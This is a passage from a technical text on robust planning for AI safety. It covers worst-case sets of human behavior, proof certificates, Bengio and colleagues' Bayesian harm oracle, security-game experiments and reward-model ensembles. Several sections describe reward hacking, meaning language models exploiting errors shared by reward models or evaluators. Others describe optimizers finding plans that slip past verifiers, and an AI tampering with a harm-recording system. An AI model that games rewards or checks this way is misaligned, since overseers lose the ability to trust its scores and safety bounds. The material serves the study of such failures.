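Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explain how to solve this equation by robust value iteration. The algorithm starts with rough values for the states, uses the equation to update each one, and repeats. With a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less, each round multiplies the error by at most γ. If γ = 0.99, about 460 rounds are enough to make the error a hundred times smaller.

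Each round requires solving a small optimization problem to find the worst distribution in K(s, a). This is easy when the set is defined by an interval for each outcome's probability. The algorithm gives every outcome its minimum probability, then assigns the remaining probability from the worst outcome to the best, raising each to its maximum until none remains.

In the earlier example, the intervals were 95–99.9% for yielding, 0–3% for freezing and 0.1–5% for walking on, and hitting a worker who had frozen counted as the worst outcome. The minimums add up to 95.1%, which leaves 4.9%. Freezing gets 3% of that and walking on gets the remaining 1.9%. This gives the worker described earlier, who yields 95% of the time, freezes 3% and walks on 2%.

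Researchers often describe this kind of planning as a game. The AI chooses an action, and an adversary, usually called "nature", then chooses the human behavior in the set that is worst for the AI. Satia and Lave noted the resemblance to a game in 1973, in the first paper on robust Markov decision processes. Grand-Clément shows that once the plan is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process in which each "action" is a choice of distribution. Standard planning algorithms can therefore compute the worst case for that plan.

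The adversary is only a way to compute a maximum, and using it doesn't require believing that warehouse workers want to be hit. The bound also holds for people who do work against the machine, such as the players who obstructed the agent throughout the kitchen experiment, as long as the set includes their behavior.

### How freely the adversary may choose

The robust Bellman equation treats one state at a time, so it lets the adversary choose independently in each state. Sets that permit this are called rectangular because they contain every combination of the choices for separate states, as a rectangle contains every combination of horizontal and vertical position within its sides. Real people behave more consistently from one state to another than these independent choices imply.

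Suppose a cart passes the same worker at two places. At a crossing, the worker is at risk only by walking on. At a loading bay, where the cart swings wide, the worker is at risk only by stopping. In either place the risky choice leads to an injury 0.8% of the time. If the worker has a fixed tendency to stop, with probability p in both places, the total risk is about

0.8% × (1 − p) + 0.8% × p = 0.8%,

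whatever p is, so the plan meets a 1% limit. A rectangular set lets the adversary make the worker walk on at the crossing and stop at the bay. The worst-case harm is then about 1.6%, and the plan fails.

Rectangularity can make the bound too high but never too low, because the set of all combinations contains the original set. The bound also holds for people whose behavior changes over time. Suilen and colleagues cite a result by Garud Iyengar for sets in which the adversary chooses separately for every state and action. If a plan always treats the same state the same way, an adversary that must keep its choices fixed does as much damage as one that can change them on every visit. So the bound covers a worker who grows impatient over the months if the range for each state includes impatient behavior.

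The two-lane aisle from earlier shows how much these assumptions can matter. Suppose the cart and the worker meet ten times, with a 1.8% chance of an injury each time they pick the same lane and no chance otherwise. The second column gives the lowest worst-case chance of an injury that any plan can achieve. The last two columns describe such problems in general, for convex sets, following Suilen and colleagues' summary of results by Wiesemann and others.

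| What the adversary may do | Lowest worst-case harm over ten meetings | What the best plan may need | Computing a plan's worst case |
|--|--|--|--|
| Choose afresh each time, after seeing the cart's lane | 16.6% | One fixed action per state | Fast |
| Choose afresh each time, without seeing the cart's lane | 8.6% | Random choices | Fast |
| Choose one lane for all ten meetings | 0.9% | Random choices and memory | NP-hard |

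The first row uses state-action rectangularity, as do the equations above, and the worker can always end up in the cart's lane. The second row uses state rectangularity, where the adversary makes one choice per state that applies to all of the AI's actions. Here the cart tosses a coin at every meeting, which keeps the risk at 0.9% each time. In a small example by Suilen and colleagues, letting the adversary see the AI's latest action lowers the AI's guaranteed reward from 75 to 55.

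In the last row, the cart tosses a coin once, notes which lane the worker takes, and uses the other lane from then on. This memory is useless against an adversary that chooses again each day, because the worker's lane today doesn't help predict tomorrow's. Rectangular planning therefore keeps a machine from using much of what it could learn by watching a particular person.

Designers can't simply drop the rectangularity assumption. Grand-Clément proves that even for one fixed plan, finding the worst case over a linked set can be as hard as deciding whether a network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once. That problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves it quickly in every case. He also proves that the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only if the set is state-rectangular once mixtures are included.

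The methods are improving within that limit. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) credits Iyengar, along with Nilim and El Ghaoui, with developing the first efficient methods for state-action rectangular sets in 2005. For a broad class of state-rectangular sets, the paper reduces the difficult step of each round to a few much simpler problems.

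### Proving a bound and searching for the worst case

A verifier doesn't have to trust the program that computed the worst case. The boxed AI can submit a certificate along with its plan, in the form of a number U(s) for every state. The numbers can't be negative, and U must be 1 wherever harm has occurred. In every other state that the plan can reach before it ends, the checker confirms that

U(s) ≥ Σ p(s′) U(s′) for every p in K(s, π(s)).

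If this holds, U at the starting state is an upper bound on the worst-case probability of harm. Whatever the adversary chooses, the average of U can't rise from one step to the next, so it ends no higher than it started. The final average is at least the probability of harm, because U is 1 in every harmful state. For a convex set, testing the corners is again enough.

Suppose the cart creeps across the aisle ten times in a shift. A suitable certificate is U = 0.1% × the number of crossings left. Each crossing adds at most 0.1% to the risk and reduces the number left by one, so the condition holds everywhere. The bound for the whole shift is 1%, which just meets the limit.

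Other verifiers search for a member of the set under which the plan does badly. If the search finds a worker who makes the harm 4%, the worst case is at least 4% and the verifier can reject the plan. If the search finds no worker who pushes the harm above the limit, the set may still contain one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* distinguishes these kinds of evidence in its scale of verification levels.

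| Level | What the verifier does |
|--|--|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Runs ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests, so that outsiders can compare systems |
| 3 | Fills test templates with random details |
| 4 | Adapts its tests to the system's responses in order to provoke failures |
| 5 | Does the same, but also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | Samples in a way that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
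| 7 | Does the same, but looks first where failures seem most likely |
| 8 | Also knows how much it has left uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | Gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | Gives such a bound with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

The certificate for ten crossings would reach Level 10. Most certificates will be far too long to read, but Dalrymple and colleagues consider Level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, because people only need to understand the checking program, which can be a few hundred lines long. In a revised version of the ARIA thesis, Dalrymple widened the programme's aim from sound bounds to Levels 7 through 9. These levels include methods that are certain to find a failure only if they run forever.

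The difference between checking plans by search and by proof matters much more when an optimizer generates the plans. Suppose a search exposes any given unsafe plan 95% of the time. If the optimizer submits 100 unsafe plans and the search misses them independently, the probability that at least one passes is 99.4%. This is the optimizer's curse again, with the search's misses in place of the model's errors. A sound proof method never certifies an unsafe plan, however many the optimizer submits.

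A proof can err in the other direction by giving a bound well above the true worst case, and the planner may then reject a safe plan. Running both a search and a proof shows how loose the bound could be. If the search finds a worker who makes the harm 4.8%, and the proof gives an upper bound of 5.2%, the worst case is between those figures.

Software for such proofs exists, but mostly for interval models. According to Suilen and colleagues, the model checkers PRISM and Storm both supported basic checks of interval models in 2024, while tools for other kinds of sets were scarce. Many of the algorithms also require the same events to have nonzero probability in every model in the set. An interval of 0–3% for freezing therefore needs special treatment, because freezing is impossible in some of the models and possible in others.

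### Letting the evidence choose the set

Worst-case planning treats every member of K equally, however badly it fits the evidence. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use the data to decide which members to consider. They imagine a committee of wise people with different theories of the world, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A vote may overrule that member, but the committee can't underestimate the danger if it adopts the highest estimate of harm that any member gives. Real theories are not equally credible, so the method uses the highest estimate among the theories that remain plausible.

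It begins with a list of theories, possibly infinite, and a prior probability for each. After every observation, Bayes' rule gives each theory a new, posterior probability. The method ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if

its posterior ≥ α × (the total posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it).

The planner rejects an action if any theory it has kept gives a probability of harm above the limit. The designers choose α, which determines how many theories the planner keeps, and a smaller α keeps more.

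The main theorem assumes that the true theory is on the list. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the method never drops the true theory. While it keeps that theory, the highest estimate of harm among the remaining theories can't be below the true figure. This holds for every action and at every time, so proposing more actions doesn't help the optimizer find one whose harm is underestimated.

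The proof uses the fact that, when the data come from the true theory, the reciprocal of that theory's posterior doesn't rise on average, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Ville's inequality then implies that the reciprocal has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value, so the posterior has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times the prior.

In the careful, hesitant and hurried models, the worker fails to yield 0.1%, 4% and 5% of the time. Suppose each model has a prior of one third, δ is 5%, and α is 1.6%, just below the maximum that the theorem allows. After 100 yields in a row, the posteriors are 97.5%, 1.8% and 0.6%. The average harm of "go" is only 0.2%, so a verifier that used the average would accept it. Bengio and colleagues' method drops the hurried model but keeps the hesitant one, so it estimates the harm at 4% and rejects "go". After four more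 yields, the method drops the hesitant model and accepts "go" with an estimate of 0.1%. If the worker really is hesitant, a run of 104 yields has a probability of 1.4%, well within the 5% chance of such a mistake that the designers accepted.

The method is most useful when a safe theory and a dangerous one fit the data equally well. Suppose all the recorded crossings took place at walking pace, and add a theory in which workers are careful at that speed but yield to faster carts only 95% of the time. This theory predicts the recordings exactly as well as the careful model does, so more recordings at walking pace can't make it less plausible relative to that model. If its prior was a tenth of the careful model's, then once the other models have negligible weight, the average harm estimate for a fast crossing is about 0.5%, and the crossing is allowed. With a small enough α, the cautious method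 keeps the new theory, estimates 5% and rejects the crossing until someone collects evidence about faster carts.

Bengio and colleagues describe a similar case in which an AI might tamper with the system that records harm. One theory predicts when harm happens, and another predicts when the system records it. The two make identical predictions while the system works, so evidence can't distinguish them. With a small α, the method is likely to keep both. If tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the method can block even the first attempt.

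The need for a small α is also a weakness. With a very long list of theories, the true one may start with a tiny prior, so the method must keep many implausible theories. When the data distinguish between theories, the method can still exclude false ones sooner than one might expect. If the true theory's prior is one in a million and δ is 1%, α must be below one in a hundred million. Even then, if the careful and hesitant models have equal priors, the method excludes the hesitant one after fewer than 500 yields in a row. But if the data never distinguish a dangerous theory from the truth, the method may never allow the plan.

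Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a small artificial problem. A program repeatedly chose among ten options and preferred those with high expected rewards, but a reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode. One of 1,024 equally likely rules determined the average rewards, and the program had up to 25 choices to learn about the rule. They ran 10,000 episodes with each safeguard.

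The safeguard rejected few actions when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values it performed much like a safeguard that used the posterior average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, sometimes the reverse. The theorem gives no guarantee in this problem unless α is below 1/1,024, so a designer who wanted one would have had to accept a very cautious system.

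The experiment also shows why a limit on each action is weaker than a limit on a whole plan. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, 25 actions have a 93% chance of causing at least one. The robust Bellman equation adds up the risk over all steps, whereas this method checks one action at a time unless the designers define harm to include later consequences.

Another theorem in the paper covers independent draws from a fixed distribution. In this case, the verifier needs only one cautious theory, the one with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm. After enough observations, this theory's estimate is at least the true probability of harm. But the theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough, and people who adapt to a machine don't produce independent draws.

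Both theorems assume exact posteriors, which nobody can compute for a rich list of theories about the world. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate the posteriors and to find the cautious theory quickly. The networks will make mistakes, and for some actions their estimates of harm will be too low. The paper lists as an open problem how to ensure that the agent proposing actions hasn't learned to find those actions.

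## Building a set that contains real human behavior

Worst-case planning protects people only if the set contains their actual behavior under the plan the AI carries out. Designers can't observe that behavior in advance, so they need some other reason to believe the set contains it. That reason can come from expert judgment, recorded behavior, physics, a theory of how people choose, or a collection of trained models.

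| Basis for the set | What goes in | What comes out | What would make it miss |
|--|--|--|--|
| Expert bounds | Judgments of people who know the work | A range for each probability, or a few extreme behaviors | Behavior that the experts never saw or imagined |
| Confidence regions | Counts of what people did | All distributions compatible with the counts | A plan that leads to situations absent from the counts |
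| Reachable sets | A person's position and physical limits | Every place the person could be at a given time | Too low a speed limit, or a person the sensors overlooked |
| Families of imperfectly rational behavior | A theory of choice and a range for its parameters | Every response that the theory permits | Goals or mistakes outside the theory |
| Ensembles | Records, plus different random seeds, data or designs | Several trained models | Errors that all the models share |

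### Expert bounds and extreme people

A supervisor who has watched the aisle for years may say that workers yield to a cart at least 95% of the time. The verifier can use 95% to 100% as the range, and anyone who disagrees can dispute a single number. But the supervisor has mostly seen ordinary days, and may never have seen how workers behave during a fire alarm or around a faster cart.

Designers can also invent extreme people to serve as the corners of a credal set. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) points out that a realistic model of a user is at least as hard to build as a good recommender, and proposes using deliberately extreme users to explore how a recommender can behave. But including a worker who always walks on would rule out every crossing, as the bare list of actions did. The designers therefore again need an expert's estimate, this time of how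 often the most careless believable worker walks on.

### Why a 95% region is not enough

A confidence region starts from counts. Suppose people have k possible actions, and the records hold n independent occasions of the same kind. By a standard inequality, there is at least a 1 − δ chance that the true probability of every event lies within

√( ln((2ᵏ − 2) / δ) / (2n) )

of its recorded frequency. With three actions, 1,000 crossings and a δ of 5%, the margin is 4.9 percentage points. Reducing it to half a point takes about 96,000 crossings. Statisticians can do much better when only one event matters: for a worker who failed to yield five times in 1,000 crossings, the 95% interval ended at 1.16%.

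A world model contains many situations, and the set must contain the real human behavior in all of them at once. Designers can ensure this by dividing δ by the number of situations. With 1,000 situations and 1,000 recorded crossings in each, the margin grows only from 4.9 to 7.6 points. If a situation has no recorded crossings, its region contains every possible distribution, and the worst case is certain harm.

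Designers who find this too strict may borrow numbers from similar situations. The usual 95% confidence then applies only to the set containing how people behaved under the plans in the records, but the verifier needs the same confidence that the set contains how people would behave under every plan the optimizer might choose.

Suppose workers fail to yield to carts at walking pace 0.5% of the time and to fast carts 5% of the time, but all the records are of carts at walking pace. With 1,000 recorded crossings, the region for the failure rate runs from about 0.16% to 1.16%. With 100,000, it runs from about 0.46% to 0.55%. If the designers apply either region to fast carts, the set excludes the true rate of 5%, and the region from the larger sample is further from that rate. The optimizer will then favor fast crossings, because they save time and appear to meet the limit.

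To cover fast carts without observing them, designers have to assume something about how behavior changes with speed. They might assume that each extra kilometer per hour raises the failure rate by at most half a percentage point. For a cart going 4 km/h faster, the first region's upper end rises to 3.16%, which is still too low to include the workers' actual failure rate. If they allow a full percentage point, it rises to 5.16%, which is high enough. Designers can't tell from the walking-pace records which assumption is right.

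It is better to observe how people behave under the new plan. If workers yield to a padded test cart at the new speed 299 times in a row, designers can rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence. The trial has to resemble the plan in other ways too, since workers who meet fast carts all day may lose patience with them. Mandel and colleagues' method for evaluating teaching policies likewise requires records of the lessons the new policy would give.

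### Limits on where a person can be

A reachable set contains every place a person could get to in a given time, so using it doesn't require predicting what they will choose to do. For example, a worker who stands 4 meters from the cart's path and can move at no more than 2 meters per second can cover at most 3 meters in the 1.5 seconds the cart needs to cross. The crossing is therefore safe even if the worker is trying to get hit.

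Reachable sets cover real behavior unusually well across plans, because a faster cart may change what a worker wants to do but doesn't change how fast the worker can run. The set can still miss real behavior if the designers choose too low a limit. A worker running at 5 meters per second covers 7.5 meters in that time and could reach the cart. The set also misses anyone the sensors fail to detect.

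Reachable sets grow quickly. After ten seconds, even the slower worker could be anywhere within 20 meters, which may include the whole aisle. A planner that must avoid all those places can do very little. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes a related problem with autonomous cars that treat people as obstacles to avoid. They may never merge onto a highway, or may get stuck at a four-way stop. Physical limits also help little when the harm depends on a decision, such as whether a patient takes a pill.

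### Families of imperfect choices

Designers can narrow the set by assuming that people pursue goals, though imperfectly. Dragan describes several versions of this assumption. In one, the person follows the best joint plan with the robot. In another, the person is short-sighted, and takes a mug from the robot in the most comfortable way even if this makes the mug awkward to put down. In a third, the person has different goals from the robot's and responds as well as possible to what the robot does.

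Sripathy, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning*, gave a simulated car a choice of driver models. The simplest predicts that the other driver will keep the same speed and direction, and the most complex treats the two drivers as players in a game. The car switches to a more complex model only when the expected benefit justifies the extra computing time. It relies on one model at a time, so it doesn't plan for the worst case across them. A worst-case planner could use the same models as a set, but that set might still miss people such as the players in the kitchen experiment who got in the agent's way instead of cooking.

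### Robust plans against real players

Some of the most direct tests of robust planning against a human model come from security games. In these games, a defender has too few guards for all the targets and assigns them at random, with probabilities that an attacker can learn before choosing a target. Los Angeles International Airport began using software based on such games in 2007. The software assumed that attackers always choose the target with the highest expected reward and break ties in the defender's favor.

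An optimizer can exploit the assumption that the attacker chooses perfectly. It may leave several targets almost equally attractive to the attacker, even though losing one of them would be far worse for the defender. A perfect attacker picks the target the plan was designed around, but a person who slightly misjudges the odds may pick the one whose loss is far worse.

In *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) replaced the assumption that the attacker always chooses the best target with a set of targets the attacker might choose. Their algorithm, COBRA, includes every target whose expected reward to the attacker is within ε of the best, and plans for the one that is worst for the defender. The set contains only the best targets when ε is zero and every target when ε is large enough. COBRA can also assume that attackers who have seen little of the guards partly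 expect them to be spread evenly across the targets.

The researchers tested this in a game where three pirates guard eight doors and the player tries to steal treasure from behind one of them. In all, 218 people played 2,960 games. In one version, where players were told the exact probability of a guard at each door, a form of COBRA earned the defender an average of −0.33 points, compared with −2.19 for the plan that assumed a perfect attacker. In another version, where deviations did less damage, the plan for a perfect attacker scored significantly higher than COBRA, though COBRA scored higher with other parameter values.

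The researchers set ε to 2.5, which put three or four of the eight doors in the set. They had no precise method for choosing this value, and picked it partly because it produced plans clearly different from the existing ones. The experiment therefore shows that a designer's guess can improve average results, but not that the set contained what players would do.

COBRA also has a sharp edge: an attacker who chooses a door just outside the set can do unlimited damage. Pita, John and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, replaced the edge with a sliding scale. Their algorithm, MATCH, requires for every target j that lacks a certain guard that

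D − D(j) ≤ β × [A(best) − A(j)].

Here A(j) is the attacker's expected reward from choosing j, D(j) is the defender's, and D is the value the defender aims to secure if the attacker chooses the best target. With β = 1, an attacker who gives up two points by choosing badly lowers the defender's expected reward to at most two points below D. This bound covers every target the attacker could pick because the game lists every possible action and its payoff, but real attackers may find a target that nobody listed.

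MATCH's rival used a single probabilistic model called quantal response, in which people choose better targets more often but not always:

probability of choosing j ∝ exp(λ × A(j)).

The higher λ is, the closer people come to choosing perfectly. Pita, John and colleagues compared planning with a single model to MATCH in 104 payoff structures, with 363 people playing 8,823 games. A statistical test rejected the model's predictions in 83 of the 100 new structures. Even in the other 17, planning with the model beat MATCH only three times.

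They then refitted λ separately for 15 structures in which MATCH had already won. The new values ran from 0.01, which makes choices nearly random, to 1.39. A narrow range around the original 0.75 would have missed many of them. The refitted model still failed the statistical test in all 15. A set that also contained mixtures of players with different values of λ might have fitted better, but they didn't test one.

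Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) reversed the result with a better human model in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*. Their model adds up the chance of meeting a guard, the reward and the penalty, each with its own weight, because they guessed that people don't multiply rewards by probabilities. They learned the weights from 33 people. In a separate test, the new model's predictions fit the players' choices in 51% of the structures, compared with 8% for the old model.

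The table counts payoff structures. A win means a statistically significant advantage in the defender's average reward.

| Robust plan and human model compared | Wins for robust plan | No significant difference | Wins for human model |
|--|--|--|--|
| MATCH and original model, online players | 42 | 52 | 6 |
| MATCH and refitted original model, 15 selected structures | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| MATCH and new model, online players | 1 | 8 | 13 |
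| MATCH and new model, intelligence experts | 3 | 13 | 6 |
| MATCH and new model, 24 targets | 3 | 11 | 8 |
| MATCH and new model refitted, 24 targets | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Improved MATCH and new model, online players | 3 | 14 | 5 |

The improved MATCH in the last row uses the new model's formula to measure the attacker's mistakes and the model itself to choose β. These changes removed most of the new model's lead. So a robust planner also benefits from a good theory of people, because the theory determines which mistakes the planner allows for and how much harm they may do. Later patrol software combined the two approaches by planning for the worst of several attacker types, each with a behavioral model.

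The researchers fitted the new model's weights to data from online players, but it also did well against 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. Its advantage was smaller against this group. It was also smaller in the larger game until the researchers refitted the model to data from that game. All these comparisons use average reward, so they don't show which approach would better keep harm within a limit.

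### Simulated drivers and shoppers

Without a good theory of how people behave, designers can train several simulators on records of their behavior. *Sim2Rec* (2023) applied this to recommendations for drivers on the ride-hailing platform DiDi. It used 15 driver simulators to train a policy that infers a driver's pattern of behavior from their reactions and adapts its recommendations to that pattern. The policy can therefore use what it learns about a particular driver, unlike a planner that assumes the worst afresh at every step.

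In a seven-day live test, the approach gained 6.9%, against 0.1% for the comparison. This is better evidence than another simulation, because real drivers could behave in ways that none of the 15 simulators had predicted. However, the test measured performance over only one week and does not put a bound on harm.

*Sim2Rec* acknowledges that the true user may lie outside the set and that a policy can exploit errors shared by all the simulators. The simulators also have to extrapolate when the policy tries actions that are missing from the records. Training more simulators on the same records doesn't show how users would react to those actions.

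Using different language models as simulated users has a similar limit. *SimRec* (2026) describes an assistant that searches, asks questions and recommends products. When Kimi-K2.6 replaced Qwen3.6-Plus as the simulated user, the top recommendation was correct less often, by 1.66 percentage points, but the system found a slightly larger share of the relevant products. Switching from Qwen3.6-Plus to GLM-5.1 improved all three reported measures. *SimRec* notes that these differences don't show which simulator gives more faithful feedback.

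Even if a designer treats the three results as a range, real shoppers may fall outside it. The simulators may all be too cooperative, like the simulated customer-service users, or share a wrong assumption, like the student models for the fractions software.

### Do ensembles stop reward hacking?

Researchers have studied shared errors most closely in reward models, which are neural networks that predict human judgments. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and gives high scores to answers that people would probably prefer. Developers then train a language model to produce answers with high scores. Reward hacking occurs when the language model raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors.

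In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether an ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores are combined, prevents this in two kinds of summarization and a helpful-assistant task. For each task and model size, they fine-tuned each of five separately pretrained networks five times, producing 25 reward models. Pretraining gives a network its general knowledge of language, and fine-tuning here taught it to predict the human judgments.

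The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. For the largest reward models in one summarization task, accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining agreed more often and tended to overrate each other's choices. A designer who looked only at held-out accuracy would have had no reason to keep more than one model.

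The researchers then combined five models at a time to choose the best of several summaries. They compared summaries using a larger reward model trained on the same human data. Summaries chosen by an average single model beat the original language model's summaries 85.3% of the time. Five models that differed only in fine-tuning raised this to 87.3%, and five that also differed in pretraining raised it to 90%.

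Ensembles also helped when the researchers trained language models with reinforcement learning. With single reward models, the judge's score often fell while the training score kept rising. This happened least often with separately pretrained ensembles. But a different judge that hadn't seen the human data found more reward hacking, so the main judge probably shared some of the ensemble's errors.

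Eisenstein and colleagues identified five habits that the ensembles failed to stop. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in the helpful-assistant data, but roughly 50% after training against the ensemble. Summaries of forum posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the researchers rewarded factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. In each case, every member of the ensemble rewarded the habit.

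The closest equivalent to worst-case planning is to give each answer the lowest score that any reward model in the set assigns. Eisenstein and colleagues found that this generally did worse than alternatives such as taking the mean, though it did slightly better than the mean with smaller reward models in one task. Using the lowest score helps only if at least one model gives a bad answer a low score.

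The effect of shared errors can be large. In the earlier case, every plan has a 10% chance of causing harm, the limit is 1%, and a single model wrongly passes 2.3% of plans. Now five such models check each plan, and a plan is accepted only if all five pass it. The models may share part of their error about a plan, but errors about different plans are independent.

| Models | Chance that a given unsafe plan passes | Chance that at least one of 10,000 passes |
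|--|--|--|
| One | 2.3% | Nearly 100% |
| Five, with independent errors | About 6 in a billion | 0.006% |
| Five, with half the error variance in common | 0.035% | 97% |
| Five, with identical errors | 2.3% | Nearly 100% |

When the five models share half their error variance, they are still far better than one model for checking a single plan. But after a search over 10,000 plans, an unsafe plan almost always passes, because the search finds plans for which the shared error is very favorable. Adding models doesn't reduce the shared error.

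*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related result for ensembles that average their scores. If the members' errors cancel out, so that their scores average to the true reward, training approaches the best achievable reward as members are added. The bound on the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n members, so a hundred times as many members make it ten times smaller. If the members share a bias, training instead approaches the policy that is best for the biased reward.

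Developers often save money by letting the members share most of their network, which makes common errors more likely. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several such designs, including one that gives a shared network several small output layers. According to the review, a comparison found this design less effective against reward hacking than giving each member its own small set of adjustments within the network.

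Using different evaluators doesn't guarantee independence either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on grade-school math problems, using language models' evaluations as the reward. The correct answers were known, so the researchers could compare the reward with the model's actual accuracy. With one evaluator, accuracy rose at first and later collapsed. With several, the reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training while the reward kept rising. The model had apparently found strategies that worked on all the evaluators.

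Eisenstein and colleagues explain why disagreement within an ensemble can be a poor warning. Ensembles often represent uncertainty well for answers near the line between good and bad, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Optimization moves answers away from the training data. Sets computed by formula from the human judgments don't solve this, because they account for the limited number of judgments but not for what the networks learned in pretraining.

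They recommend methods that account for how far new answers lie from the training data. For the cart, such a method would widen the set as the speed moves away from walking pace. The designers would still have to choose how quickly to widen it, as with the choice between a half point and a full point per kilometer per hour.

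## When real people behave in ways no model in the set allows

No method of building a set of models can ensure that the set includes how people will really behave. If their behavior falls outside the set, how much of the guarantee still holds depends on how far outside it falls and how much the plan relies on what people do.

### A short distance outside the set

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The designers' set for the warehouse cart contains workers who yield between 95% and 99.9% of the time. A worker who yields 94% of the time is therefore 0.01 from the nearest member.

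Suppose that in every situation the plan can lead to, real behavior is within a distance ε of some member of the set, and that the plan takes H steps. Imagine carrying out the plan twice, once with real people and once with the nearest member, and making the two runs match whenever the probabilities allow it. As with the earlier bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ, they match for the whole task with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ᴴ. Harm that happens only in the real run requires a mismatch. The true probability of harm is therefore at most

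W(π) + 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ ≤ W(π) + Hε,

where W(π) is the worst-case harm over the set. The nearest member may differ from one situation to the next. In that case the set has to be rectangular, because otherwise W(π) doesn't cover someone who behaves like one member at the crossing and like another at the loading bay.

A two-state example from Lobel and Parr shows why no general bound of this kind can be lower. In one model, a process that starts in the good state stays there. In the other, it moves to the bad state with probability ε at each step and never returns. After H steps, the chance that it has moved is exactly 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ. Errors in total reward can grow faster than this, and in the standard simulation lemma they grow with the square of the effective horizon, as Luo and colleagues note. An early mistake can reduce reward at every later step, whereas the probability of harm depends only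 on whether an injury happens at all.

The bound requires a smaller ε for longer tasks. Suppose the worst case in the set is 0.5% and the limit is 1%. Then ε can be as large as 0.005 for a single crossing, but no larger than 0.00005 for a task of a hundred crossings. A thousand recorded crossings give the rate of even a rare failure only to within about half a percentage point, which is a hundred times too coarse for the longer task.

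Once Hε approaches 1, the bound excludes nothing. A small average distance isn't enough either, because the optimizer's plan determines which situations arise. Suppose workers yield 95% of the time during the first seven hours of a shift but only 40% of the time in the last hour, when many of them are looking at their phones. In every model in the set, the chance of yielding is the same at all hours. The cart uses "creep", with a brake that fails 2% of the time. If it spreads its crossings evenly over the shift, 0.24% of them cause harm. But if the aisle is emptiest in the last hour, the optimizer can save time by moving all the crossings there, which raises the true rate of harm to 1.2%. The verifier reports at most 0.1% for both schedules. Adding more models with the same assumption wouldn't help, just as adding more reward models didn't remove the errors they shared.

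### Plans that need little from people

The table shows the probability of harm at one crossing for workers inside and outside the set.

| Plan | Worst worker in the set (yields 95%) | Distracted worker (yields 60%) | Worker who never yields | Lowest rate of yielding that meets a 1% limit |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Go | 5% | 40% | 100% | 99% |
| Creep | 0.1% | 0.8% | 2% | 50% |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

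The distracted worker is far outside the set, at a distance of 0.35. The general bound would allow "creep" to cause harm 35.1% of the time, but the true figure is 0.8%, which is still within the limit. The bound is so high because it covers the case where every departure from the model ends in an injury, but under "creep" only 2% of them do.

A better bound takes this into account. Let L be the largest difference that a person's choice can make to the probability of harm at one step. If the choice affects harm only at that step, the true probability is at most

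W(π) + HεL.

For "go", L is 1, and the bound for the distracted worker is 5% + 35% = 40%. For "creep", L is 0.02, and the bound is 0.1% + 0.35 × 2% = 0.8%. Both bounds equal the true figures. A planner could report L along with the worst-case harm to show people how much a plan depends on the set being right.

"Creep" can still fail. Workers who meet the cart every day may learn that it always stops for them, and may no longer yield. This is another case of performative prediction, here caused by the cart's own caution. If workers stop yielding, the probability of harm rises to 2% per crossing, twice the limit. Over a shift of ten crossings it rises to about 18%, although the certificate gave an upper bound of 1% for the shift. The certificate's arithmetic was correct, but it relied on workers yielding at least 95% of the time.

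If engineers halved the brake's failure rate to 1%, "creep" would meet the limit for a single crossing whatever the workers did. The designers would then no longer need a model of whether workers yield, though they would still need to know that the brake is no more likely to fail when workers don't yield.

### Planning as if every model were wrong

Economists have a theory for decision makers who find their models useful but don't believe any of them. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted it from robust control, a branch of engineering that designs controllers to work even when the model of the machine is inexact. Their planner starts from one model, q, and imagines an opponent who can replace it with any other distribution, p, but faces a penalty that grows as p moves further from q.

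Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, provide a foundation for extending this to a set of models. One of their examples is a government choosing a climate policy with the help of several climate models, all of which are simplifications. They call the models that experts have reasons to propose "structured". All other distributions are "unstructured", and serve only as a "protective belt" around the structured ones. Written for a probability of harm, with K as the set of structured models, the most convenient version of their rule gives a plan the score

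max over p of { P_p(harm | π) − λ × min over q in K of R(p‖q) }.

R is relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The number λ determines the penalty for leaving the set, so a smaller λ represents a greater fear that all the models are wrong.

It looks as if the planner would have to search through every possible distribution, but Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues give a formula that uses only the structured models. Suppose the designers of the cart trust their model of the brake and doubt only their models of the worker. If r(x) is the probability of harm when the worker does x, the score becomes

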